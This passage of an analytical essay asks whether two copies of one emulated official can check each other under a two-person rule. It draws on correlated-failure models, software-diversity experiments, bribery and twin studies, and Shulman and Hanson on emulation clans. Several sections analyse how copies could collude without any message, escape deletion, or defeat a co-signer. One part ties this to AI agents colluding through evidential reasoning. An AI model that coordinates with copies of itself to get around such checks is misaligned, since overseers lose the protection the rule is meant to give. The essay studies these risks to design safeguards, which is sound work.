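The Roman Republic solved the problem of dismissal by electing both members of the pair. Each year the citizens chose two consuls with equal powers. Either could veto the other's acts, and neither could remove the other. The veto could block an act but not compel one, so a consul who wanted to act needed his colleague to agree or at least not object.

The Romans also found ways to limit deadlock. In the city, the consuls took turns presiding over public business, a month at a time. They often commanded separate armies, and when they campaigned together they sometimes alternated command daily. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, who outranked both consuls for up to six months. Each arrangement kept the state working by suspending some of the protection of having two equal officers, much as the Peters bill drops the certificate when missiles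 are on their way.

A consul's veto depended on other people's willingness to respect it. In 59 BC Marcus Bibulus tried to block a land law proposed by his fellow consul, Julius Caesar. Caesar's supporters drove Bibulus from the Forum, and the law passed. Bibulus spent most of the year at home issuing protests, and Romans joked that the consuls that year were Julius and Caesar.

Countersignature is stricter because the second official must actively approve. Under Belgium's constitution, for instance, an act of the king takes effect only once a minister has signed it and so taken responsibility for it. This arrangement is safer for A1 and A2. If A1's orders took effect unless A2 objected, anyone who could pause A2 or keep an order from her could get the order through. If her signature were required, pausing her would block it.

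### Acts that suit the rule

The two-person rule suits only a small part of an official's work. It should cover few acts, because an official who countersigns three hundred licences a day will probably stop reading them. Each act should also have a definite moment when the second official can refuse. A foreign minister who antagonizes an ally over two years of meetings never reaches such a moment. An official who wants to avoid one may split a large decision into small steps that each look harmless.

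Irreversibility matters because courts, auditors and successors can correct most other mistakes later, usually with less effort than assigning a second official to every decision. They cannot undo opening the spillway, launching a weapon or deleting the only saved state of an emulation. Finally, the second official needs a stated standard, such as the gauge readings and the police report at the dam, so that a refusal rests on a defect in the order and not merely on a difference of opinion.

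A1 and A2 would therefore each work alone for most of the day, on budgets, appointments and negotiations, and would need each other only for the orders on a short list. People outside their lineage should write that list and its standards, because if A had never thought to ask whether anyone was camping in the valley, A1 would probably leave the question out and A2 probably wouldn't notice the omission.

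## Whether a copy catches the other's mistakes

Suppose A's instructors taught her that the dam has two separate water gauges, when both display the reading of a single sensor. Her copies, A1 and A2, both inherit this belief. If the sensor sticks, the two figures will still match, A1 will take the match as confirmation, and A2 will accept the figures for the same reason. But if A1 misreads a 1 as a 7 on a printout, A2 will probably read it correctly.

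### Slips, passing states and false beliefs

A random lapse, such as the misread digit, would probably not recur if the same person did the task again. A passing state, such as fatigue, makes lapses more likely for a few hours. A mistake that comes from what someone believes or cannot see recurs whenever the same situation does. Engineers call such faults systematic. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a systematic fault that has appeared once is certain to reappear in exactly the same circumstances.

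| Error | Example at the dam | Does a copy share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random lapse | Misreading a digit | No, provided something makes the two runs differ |
| Passing state | Skimming a report after 14 hours on duty | Only if both are in that state at once |
| False belief or blind spot | Taking one sensor for two | Yes, until separate experience corrects one of them |

The proviso about random lapses matters because an emulation is a program. Littlewood (2002) points out in *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence* that identical copies of a program always fail together, so running one program twice gives no protection against its faults. Emulations might fail together too. If A1 and A2 started from one template and received the same inputs at the same instants, they could misread the same digit at the same moment. Their slips would be separate only if something differed between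 the runs, such as the order in which they read the documents or the random numbers the software used to imitate noise in the brain.

Temporary states such as tiredness are easier to manage. Suppose an alert officer fails on 0.1 percent of orders and a tired one on 5 percent, and each officer is tired for a tenth of her working hours. If A1 and A2 always tire together, because they started from the same save and work the same shift, they both fail on the same order about 0.025 percent of the time. This falls to about 0.0035 percent if their tired hours are random, and about 0.001 percent if they are never tired at the same time. A ministry could stagger their shifts, or follow Shulman's suggestion and start each of them from a well-rested save, though neither measure would help with the gauges.

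### The mathematics of failing together

Two officers who decide without communicating can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², or 0.26, because both coins respond to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

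For the officers, the condition is the case in front of them. Let f(x) be the probability that an emulation of A fails on case x, and let E stand for the average over all cases, weighted by how often each arises. If the two copies' lapses are independent once the case is fixed, both fail on case x with probability f(x)². Averaged over all cases, the probability of a joint failure is

E[f²] = (E f)² + Var f

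The term (E f)² is the probability that both officers fail if they fail independently. Var f, the variance, measures how much A's chance of failing changes from case to case. It can't be negative, so two copies never do better than two independent officers, and they do as well only if A finds every case equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee emphasize that a low failure rate doesn't imply independence. If an officer is nearly always right but has one serious blind spot, a copy may catch almost none of the officer's mistakes.

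If the second officer is B1, who fails on case x with probability g(x), the formula becomes

E[f·g] = E f · E g + Cov(f, g)

The covariance, Cov(f, g), is positive if A and B tend to find the same cases hard and negative if each tends to do well on the cases the other finds hard. This version comes from Littlewood and Miller (1989), who extended Eckhardt and Lee's work to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. If the covariance is negative, two different people are less likely to miss the same case than if their mistakes were independent, which is never true of two copies.

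These models describe software and machinery, so applying them to copies of a person is an inference. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, f(x) is the share of a population of programmers whose programs fail on input x. Hughes's hardware model is a closer match for A1 and A2. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates it with two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. When each pump fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is between p² and p. It equals p if every set of conditions stops either all such pumps or none, in which case the second pump adds no protection.

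### A worked example

Suppose a million defective orders reach A1, who should refuse them all. In 99 percent of them the defect is easy to see, and she misses it with probability 0.001. The other 1 percent depend on the stuck sensor, and she misses those defects with probability 0.9. The numbers are invented. B1 is equally reliable overall, but different cases may be hard for her.

| Who must approve | Defective orders approved | Per million |
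|---|---|---|
| A1 alone | 1.0% | 9,990 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.81% | 8,101 |
| A1 and B1, sharing half their hard cases | 0.41% | 4,060 |
| Two officers who fail independently | 0.01% | 100 |
| A1 and B1, sharing no hard cases | 0.002% | 19 |

A2 catches 989 of A1's 990 mistakes on easy orders, but only 900 of the 9,000 on hard orders. When A1 approves a defective order, A2 has an 81 percent chance of approving it too, although she is wrong only 1 percent of the time overall.

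Better training can make the copy even less useful. If A learned to avoid every slip on easy orders but kept her belief about the gauges, A1 alone would pass 9,000 defective orders and the pair would pass 8,100, so A2 would miss 90 percent of A1's mistakes. Littlewood similarly worries that engineers may improve each component of a machine without removing the faults that all the components share.

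Adding more copies would help only slowly. If every copy had to approve, it would take 60 copies of A to match the protection of A1 and a B1 who shares none of her hard cases. A majority vote would be worse. Three copies of A deciding by majority would pass 0.97 percent of the defective orders, and a very large committee of copies would pass 1.0 percent, the same as A1 alone to one decimal place. This is because, as Eckhardt and Lee show, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input where more than half the versions fail. The forum thread *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods* proposes voting and prediction markets as ways for an uploaded mind's copies to make accurate predictions, but doesn't discuss errors that all the copies share.

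The formulas can also help in choosing a partner. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied a covariance formula to a specialist reading breast X-rays with a program that marks suspicious areas. They distinguish the benefit of doing a task twice, which reduces random errors, from the benefit of using two different readers, which reduces systematic ones. They note that a program especially good at finding the cancers people miss could be very useful even if it were much worse at finding most others. The same should apply to B1. If she had five times as many hard cases as A1 but shared none of A1's, she would pass 4.6 percent of defective orders alone, but she and A1 together would pass only about 0.005 percent, compared with 0.81 percent for the two copies.

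If a ministry has emulations of both A and B and two posts that each need a pair, it should put one A and one B in each post. The square of f − g can't be negative, so E[f·g] is at most the average of E[f²] and E[g²]. The two members of a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average for a pair of A's and a pair of B's, and less often if A and B differ in what they find hard.

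Copies do have one advantage, which is that they may block fewer good orders by mistake. If wrongful refusals followed the same pattern as wrongful approvals, A1 and A2 would together block about 1.2 percent of good orders, while A1 and a B1 with different hard cases would block about 2 percent. The extra refusals do little harm when refusing is safe, but it may not be safe at the dam.

### The nuclear industry's dependence scale

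Analysts of nuclear plants rarely know f(x) for an operator, so they use a cruder method. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278, 1983) defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026) give the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Each formula gives the probability that the second action fails if the first has failed, where p is the second action's failure probability on its own. The last column below assumes that the first action also fails 1 percent of the time.

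| Dependence | Formula | Second fails, p = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 5.95% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15.1% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 0.505% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The two copies in the worked example, at 81 percent, fall between high and complete dependence. A1 and the B1 who shares half her hard cases fall between moderate and high dependence. The scale has no level for a partner who does better than an independent one would.

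An analyst picks the level based on factors such as how closely two tasks are related and how near they are in space and time. Two copies in different buildings could therefore be rated almost independent if nobody asked where their beliefs came from.

Yang and Park write that the handbook gave no documented basis for its percentages and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20 to 100 percent, compared with 50 percent for the handbook's high level. Each student performed both actions in a pair, so the estimates describe how one person's errors cluster, which is closer to the situation of two copies than a study of two strangers would be. But each estimate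 rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, too few to support a number for A1 and A2.

### Programs by different authors

Engineers have long hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The experimenters then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

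Six of the programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the programs had failed independently, only about 125 joint failures would be expected from their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

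Sharing a university did not explain the overlap. One program from California failed all 323 times that one from Virginia did. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for only one of the two angles that show it. One of the affected programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

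Knight and Leveson limited their claim. They tested one problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless. They later defended the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The experiment is only an analogy for emulated officials, since an official can stop and ask whether two gauges share a sensor, which a finished program can't do. The 27 programs were written by 27 different people, so the result applies more to A1 and B1 than to two copies of the same official. It suggests that a second lineage may have many of the same blind spots as the first, especially if both officers learned from the same instructors. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove unusual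 mistakes more readily than common ones. If examinations for office do the same, the errors that A and B still have after passing could be the ones they share.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. This would be a reason to correct A's and B's known errors without putting both through the same course.

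### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a 2021 finding by Westbrook and colleagues that staff complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90 percent of the time, but the two checks were truly independent in only 1 percent of administrations. If one nurse tells the other what to expect, the second tends to confirm it and may miss an error. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

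Emulations would make some of these problems easier to solve. The host operator could give A2 the original documents and withhold A1's answer until A2 had recorded her own, which is hard to enforce on a busy ward. Nurses in another study described by Human Reliability complained that second checkers were hard to find and that routine made checkers complacent. Technicians could start a copy whenever an order needed checking, and a fresh copy would have no memory of earlier routine checks.

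But a nurse who checks independently also has a different history from the first nurse. A2 might work alone from the original documents and still draw the same wrong conclusion about the gauges.

### Errors that language models share

More recent evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for models that were individually accurate. Choosing the two best candidates for a pair may therefore mean choosing the two whose errors are most alike.

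Whether two wrong answers match can matter as much as how often both officers are wrong. If A1 and A2 each calculated how far to open the spillway gates, and one wrote three metres and the other four, they could both be wrong, but the mismatch would stop the order. If they could only approve or refuse, two mistaken approvals would always match. Requiring each officer to record her calculation would therefore expose some shared failures that two signatures would hide, though probably not those in which both officers reasoned from the same false belief.

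This evidence is also only an analogy. Two models from one developer have different parameters, so they resemble people who went to the same school more than copies of one person, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how an official weighs an unfamiliar order when lives depend on it. The study supports the general point that a common origin can produce common errors, but we can't get a value of f(x) for A from it.

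Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made code so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program. Emulation could similarly make extra officials cheap, though they would be copies.

### Comparing copies to detect tampering

Comparing two copies of the same official is a better way to detect machine faults than comparing two different officials. Identical processes that receive identical inputs should produce identical outputs. If A1 approves an order and A2, running in step with her on another computer, refuses it, something must have differed between the two runs. A memory chip may have failed, a document may have arrived corrupted, or somebody may have edited one of the copies. A disagreement between A1 and B1 is much weaker evidence of such a problem, because two different people often disagree in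 good faith.

Engineers already stop dangerous systems by comparing the outputs of two programs. Knight and Leveson describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on separate processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red if two programs disagree. In both cases the designers used differently written programs to catch programming mistakes. Using identical emulations to catch tampering would be a new use of the method.

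For the comparison to work, A1 and A2 would have to start from exactly the same state, receive every input at the same point in their processing and use the same random numbers. Otherwise the host operator couldn't tell interference from ordinary divergence. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs that calculated the same result in a different order got slightly different numbers, which made correct versions appear to have failed. A brain model performs an enormous number of calculations, so a tiny difference early on might grow into a different decision.

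These conditions conflict with those that let a copy catch random lapses. If the two officers run in step, A2 repeats every slip that A1 makes. But if their runs differ enough for A2 to catch slips, a disagreement may mean only that one of them slipped. A ministry that wanted both protections could run each officer twice, comparing her with her exact duplicate and using the other officer to check for slips. This would take twice as much computing.

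A mismatch also doesn't show which officer has the fault. After a mismatch, the A310 can disconnect the system and still land safely using backup procedures, and a train can wait at a red signal. But the dam may have no safe state, since keeping the gates closed could be as dangerous as opening them. Someone outside the pair would then have to examine both runs or decide on the order without them.

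Agreement shows even less, because it can't rule out an identical change to both officers or false information that reaches both, and it can't show that the template's judgement is sound. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments accepted an answer as correct whenever both programs gave it, and so could have missed any error the programs shared. If the sensor behind the gauges sticks, A1 and A2 may both decide to open the spillway for the same reasons, and every recorded number will match.

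## Whether a copy would refuse to join a betrayal

Suppose a land speculator offers A1 a fortune to open the spillway when no flood is coming, so he can buy the ruined farms cheaply. Unlike an officer who trusts a stuck gauge, A1 would know the order was wrong. But she can't carry it out without A2's signature, so she has to find out whether A2 would join her, and A2 may report her for asking. Much of the rule's power to deter betrayal comes from that risk.

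There is evidence that the risk of being reported deters people. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, describe a bribery experiment with 2,506 participants in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor who might report it was present, and they attribute the fall to the participants' belief that the monitor would expose them. A partner deters in the same way only if the would-be traitor expects the partner to be honest, and A1 may expect A2 to be about as honest as A1 is.

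### The risk of asking

For A1, asking is a bet. Let q be the chance that A2 agrees, G what A1 gains if the plot succeeds, and L what she loses if A2 reports her. On average, asking is worth

qG − (1 − q)L

which is positive when

q > L/(G + L)

If A1 would lose nine times as much from exposure as she would gain from success, then G = 1 and L = 9, and she should ask A2 only if she is more than 90 percent sure that A2 would join.

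How sure she can be depends on how common disloyalty is and how alike the two officers are. Let r be the fraction of officers who would accept such an offer, and let ρ be the correlation between two partners' willingness. It is 0 if one partner's willingness reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always both willing or both unwilling. The chance that both are willing is r² + ρr(1 − r). Dividing this by r, the chance that A1 is willing, gives the chance that A2 is willing if A1 is:

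q = r + ρ(1 − r)

Suppose one officer in a thousand is willing. For two strangers, ρ is 0, so q is 0.001 and a traitor who asked would lose 8.99 on average. If ρ is 0.95 for copies, q is also about 0.95, above the threshold, and A1 gains about 0.5 on average by asking. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure ρ for copies. With these stakes, A1 gains on average by asking only if ρ is above about 0.9.

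| Out of a million pairs | Strangers | Copies, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers willing | 1 | 950 |
| Exactly one willing | 1,998 | 100 |
| Neither willing | 998,001 | 998,950 |

Each column contains 2,000 willing officers. Copying doesn't make willing officers more common, but it pairs them with each other, so the chance that both officers in a pair are willing to betray rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Even the one pair of willing strangers would probably do nothing, because neither would dare to ask the other.

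An advantage of using copies is that few loyal officers would have a disloyal partner. This matters if a lone traitor can sometimes succeed anyway, for instance by tricking her partner. But if every pair of willing officers goes through with the betrayal, copies are safer only when a lone traitor succeeds against a loyal partner more than half the time, for any r and any ρ above zero. A two-person rule that failed that often against a lone traitor would be of little use, whether or not the officers were copies.

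The model treats the approach as one all-or-nothing question, but a real conspirator would probably start with a hint. A1 might joke about the speculator's offer and watch how A2 reacts. A hint that she can take back reduces L, and if L fell to equal G, she would need to be only 50 percent sure. Someone proposing treason to a stranger would still be far less sure than that. Minor offences are different because many more people are willing to commit them and the consequences of exposure are milder. The missile officers who left a blast door open while one of them slept could probably guess that a tired colleague would sympathize.

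The source of the temptation also affects ρ. If A1 is willing because of a grudge from before the scan, A2 has the same grudge. If A1 ran up a gambling debt last week, A2 doesn't owe the money, although she might have gambled too given the same chance.

### Agreement without a conversation

Copies may not need to ask each other to join a betrayal. Suppose the speculator sends the same offer to A1 and A2 separately, and they can't communicate before each decides whether to sign. A1 knows that A2 has her character and has received the same offer, so if A1 feels inclined to sign, A2 probably does too. A lone signature would expose whoever gave it, so A1 faces the same bet as before and signs if q is above the same threshold. But this time neither has said anything that the other could report or an investigator could find on a recording. If both sign, the record shows only an order with two valid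 approvals.

This resembles a puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells can each testify against the other or stay silent. Whatever the other does, testifying shortens a prisoner's own sentence, yet both serve longer if both testify than if both stay silent. Suppose the prisoners are exact copies in identical cells. They will choose alike, so either both will testify or both will stay silent, and silence is better for both. Some philosophers conclude that each should stay silent, because her silence is evidence that the other will too. Others reply that each prisoner's choice doesn't affect the other's, so she should still testify.

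A1 can avoid most of this dispute because she wants to sign only if A2 signs, whereas a prisoner does better by testifying even if she is certain that her copy will stay silent. A1 therefore needs to predict A2 well, and both sides could accept her own inclination as evidence of what A2 will do.

A government that relies on a two-person rule wants its officers to be bad at cooperating in a betrayal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists "evidential reasoning", in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what others will do, as a research direction for reducing conflict between AI agents. The paper also counts unwanted cooperation, which it calls collusion, as a failure in its own right. Evidential reasoning could help agents avoid conflict, but it could also help two officers commit a crime together.

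In practice, two silent conspirators still have to choose the same act, and often the same moment, without having agreed on either. Psychologists call this skill tacit coordination and have studied it in twins. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* reports on children aged 7 to 13 who answered questions both individually and while trying to match their twin's answers. The 53 pairs of identical twins agreed more often than both the 85 fraternal pairs and the 42 pairs of "virtual twins", who are unrelated siblings of the same age. Growing up together therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

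McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014), in *Meeting of minds*, found the same advantage in 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. Niculae, Segal and Marelich (2020), in *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination*, found it again with prompts such as "name a book". Naming the same book as a sibling is very different from flooding a valley, and a wrong guess has no consequences. But identical twins have different memories, and copies start with the same ones, so A1 and A2 would probably match each other more often than any twins do.

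### How loyal and how alike are twins?

Twins also provide some evidence about loyalty. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game. Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins, and being identical was also linked to how steadily a pair cooperated from round to round.

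In a larger survey, the difference was small. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, questioned 1,443 adult twins in the Spanish region of Murcia by telephone. On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins rated their willingness to die for their twin at 7.91 on average, and fraternal twins at 7.44. Among same-sex pairs, the gap between women (8.21) and men (7.14) was larger. Identical and fraternal twins did not differ in their willingness to fight for each other.

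Some families had been wrong about which kind of twins they had. Identical twins whose families had taken them for fraternal scored 7.86, close to the 8.03 of identical twins whose families had been right. Tornero and colleagues conclude that the twins acted according to their real relationship, not the one they had been told about. The scores come from a telephone survey, and twins may not act in a crisis as they say they would.

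In the approach model, whether partners yield to the same temptations matters more than whether they love each other. Twins playing the ultimatum game offer a rough guide to this. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, had Swedish twins play for real money. According to Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*, the lowest offer that people would accept averaged about a third of the total. An identical twin's minimum helped to predict the other twin's, but a fraternal twin's did not, and the researchers thought genes might explain at least 40 percent of the variation.

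If genes alone made twins alike, and explained exactly 40 percent of the variation, the correlation between identical twins would be 0.4. This figure is for a taste for fair shares, not a readiness to commit treason, but it can serve as an illustration. With ρ = 0.4 and the other figures unchanged, q is 0.4, so a disloyal twin still wouldn't dare to ask the other to join. About 400 in a million pairs of twins would consist of two willing officers, compared with one in a million pairs of strangers. By this crude estimate, the rule would keep much of its deterrence with identical twins but lose it with copies whose ρ is 0.95.

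### Two officials and one bribe

Many anti-corruption guidelines recommend a "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two officials to take part in a decision. The usual reasoning is that two people are harder to bribe than one. If each would independently take a bribe with probability p, the probability that both would take one is p².

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. A player acting as a firm could send up to 12 units of money to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units on a corrupt favour that earned the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The public's losses came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders. In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two disagreed twice,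 they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either of them could block the deal.

| Who decided | Corrupt deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each paid the full bribe | 47% |
| Two officials who split the bribe | 42% |

Adding an official with a veto nearly doubled corruption. If the two officials had decided independently, the rate would have been roughly 6 percent, or somewhat more because both saw the same bribe and a large one tempts almost everybody. Schikora explains that the pairs saw more clearly that returning favours would earn them more over the game's ten rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced arguments about the public. Pairs were slightly stricter than single officials about small bribes, but much more likely to do the favour after a large one.

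The experiment left out reporting, the part of the nuclear rule that matters most for deterrence. An official who disapproved could refuse but could not report her colleague, so nobody risked anything by proposing the deal. In the approach model, L was close to zero and asking was almost always worthwhile. The officials were also strangers and anonymous to each other. The results are not direct evidence about copies, but they suggest that a veto can be weak protection unless the person who refuses can also expose the person who asked.

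Other experiments have had different results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. A seminar paper by Horten, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, lists two earlier experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it.

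*Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) covers joint dishonesty beyond bribery, combining 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task. People cheated together more when the financial incentives were high and when no third party suffered. They also cheated more in laboratories than in field studies, so Schikora's percentages may overstate what happens in real offices. The farmers in the valley would certainly suffer, and the thought of them might restrain A1, but it would affect A2 in much the same way. Both officers might therefore refuse, but concern for the farmers wouldn't make one refuse where the other agreed.

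### Shulman and Hanson on shared loyalty

Shulman describes officers whom a government would delete and replace before their outlook could drift. These officers would have a very high ρ. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argues that such a group could work together even where no law could enforce an agreement between its members.

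An emulation might accept deletion because of her views about identity. Many people who have considered the question agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, even if the survivor is not strictly the same person. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that this case involves a person's successor, not two copies existing side by side. He adds that someone with a narrower view of identity might still accept deletion for a cause, much as a soldier might die for her country.

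These attitudes would change L as well as q. A1 would fear punishment less if she believed that A2 would carry on her life for her. If this reduced L from 9 to 1, A1 would need to be only 50 percent sure of A2, so copies that had diverged somewhat could still conspire. Their loyalty would protect the valley if they were devoted to the constitution, since both would then turn the speculator away, but copies devoted to their own lineage might both accept.

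In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman that values tend to be more unified within a brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation. This suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they do. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work. A government that kept replacing its officers with new copies of one template would also lose much of what they had learned, because there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks.

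Hanson also doubts that the expense would bring much benefit. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly, and he thinks property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could even agree to the terms of her life, including when it would end, before being created. He concedes that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values, and so could coordinate "a bit better".

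This reply is more convincing about whole civilizations than about two officers at a console. Hanson says that successful groups often enforce shared values on a small scale, and a pair is the smallest possible group. A plot also requires agreement about only one act. The contracts that he recommends in place of shared values wouldn't help A1 and A2, since no court will enforce a promise to share a bribe. Schikora likewise says that bribery in general has to rely on trust because it is illegal. Shared values may therefore be worth more to two traitors than to two honest traders, who can use contracts.

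In another Overcoming Bias post, about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Hanson writes that clans of copies would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than families do. He expects firms and cities of emulations to watch for nepotism within these clans and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. He bases this on the industrial economy, which weakened family clans because people needed to change jobs, move to cities and deal fairly with outsiders. A ministry that took the same precautions would hesitate to give both keys to A's lineage, even if it thought Shulman's superorganisms unlikely.

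### Would selfish copies inform on each other?

Copies could share all their values and still have opposed interests. If A1 and A2 each care only about themselves, each wants the speculator's fortune for herself. A commenter on Hanson's post about Shulman similarly argued that emulations who all put the individual first would gain little as a superorganism.

A ministry could exploit this rivalry by paying informers. Suppose A2 would gain G by joining the plot and R by reporting it. If R is larger and A2 is purely selfish, she reports A1. A1 would do the same in her place, so A1 knows not to ask. The two would then deter each other even if ρ were 1. Leib suggests a related measure for ordinary workplaces, forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in a scheme. But rewards also give each officer a reason to invent a plot and accuse the other.

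The defence works best when the copies can't share the prize, as when both want to be the one who rules. Money is easy to share, and in Schikora's experiment, splitting the bribe between two officials reduced success only from 47 to 42 percent, with the bribers offering more to make up for the split. Copies can also share an escape, which Shulman expects self-concerned emulations to prefer to deletion. If the ministry shuts down A1 and A2 every evening and starts replacements from the template, both have the same reason to escape, and neither loses anything if the other does too. No reward is likely to tempt officers who are acting for a cause.

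Selfish people might also choose not to have selfish copies. Shulman imagines someone who cares only about her own future selves, and about all of them equally. She would do best if her copies cared about one another, so she would have reason to encourage this. If A thought that way before the scan, A1 and A2 might be more loyal to each other than A ever was to anyone else.

*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of genetic clones, predicts deep loyalty within each clan but considerable disagreement about politics and religion, because genes influence those views less. That disagreement might protect a pair of genetic clones against a political plot. It would protect A1 and A2 less, because they share A's genes and also the memories and arguments that formed her politics.

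### Knowing how the other lies

A2 also knows from experience which excuses A makes, which subjects she avoids and how her reports read when she is hiding something. If A1 alone has turned traitor, A2 may notice sooner than a stranger would. But in the table above, only about one in ten of the pairs with a traitor also have a loyal partner. In the rest, both copies are traitors, so A2 has no wish to catch A1.

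A1 knows A2 as well as A2 knows her, so she can anticipate what A2 will look for and avoid it. She also knows which argument is most likely to win A2 over, because it is probably the one that persuaded her. A may also have lied to herself. If she always excused her lapses as loyalty to her friends, A1 will offer that excuse and A2 may sincerely believe it. B1 knows less about A's habits, but A1 is less sure what B1 will notice, believe or forgive.

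### One character, vetted twice

If A was trustworthy when technicians saved the template, A1 and A2 will probably both be trustworthy, and the ministry will be safe. But it would have been almost as safe with A1 alone. In the example, a single officer has a 1,000 in a million chance of being disloyal, and a pair of copies has a 950 in a million chance of both being disloyal. Adding A2 therefore removes 5 percent of the risk, whereas adding a stranger removes 99.9 percent. Better vetting also reduces the risk more when the officers are strangers. If examiners halve r, they halve the risk from a pair of copies but cut the risk from a pair of strangers to a quarter.

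To make the copies as safe as two strangers, examiners would have to make r about 950 times smaller. Shulman's tests might achieve part of this reduction. If copies of the template faced three million independent staged bribes and none accepted, the examiners could be 95 percent confident that the template would accept fewer than one such bribe in a million. They would still know little about temptations they had not thought to stage. Testing A2 separately would add almost nothing, because the tested copies were as much copies of her as of A1.

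A betrayal could do more damage if the ministry uses one template throughout. If it fills a thousand two-person posts with copies of A, there is one chance in a thousand that nearly all of its officers are willing to betray it. If it filled the same posts with unrelated people, it would expect about two disloyal officers among the two thousand, and their partners would almost certainly be loyal.

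## When a fork counts as a second person

A1 and A2 won't stay alike forever. If they live apart for ten years, A2 may notice defects that A1 misses and refuse offers that A1 would take. A ministry that wanted two forks of one lineage to share a post would need a way to decide when they had become two people. It could count running emulations, count lineages, or measure how differently the two officers decide.

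### One person per running emulation

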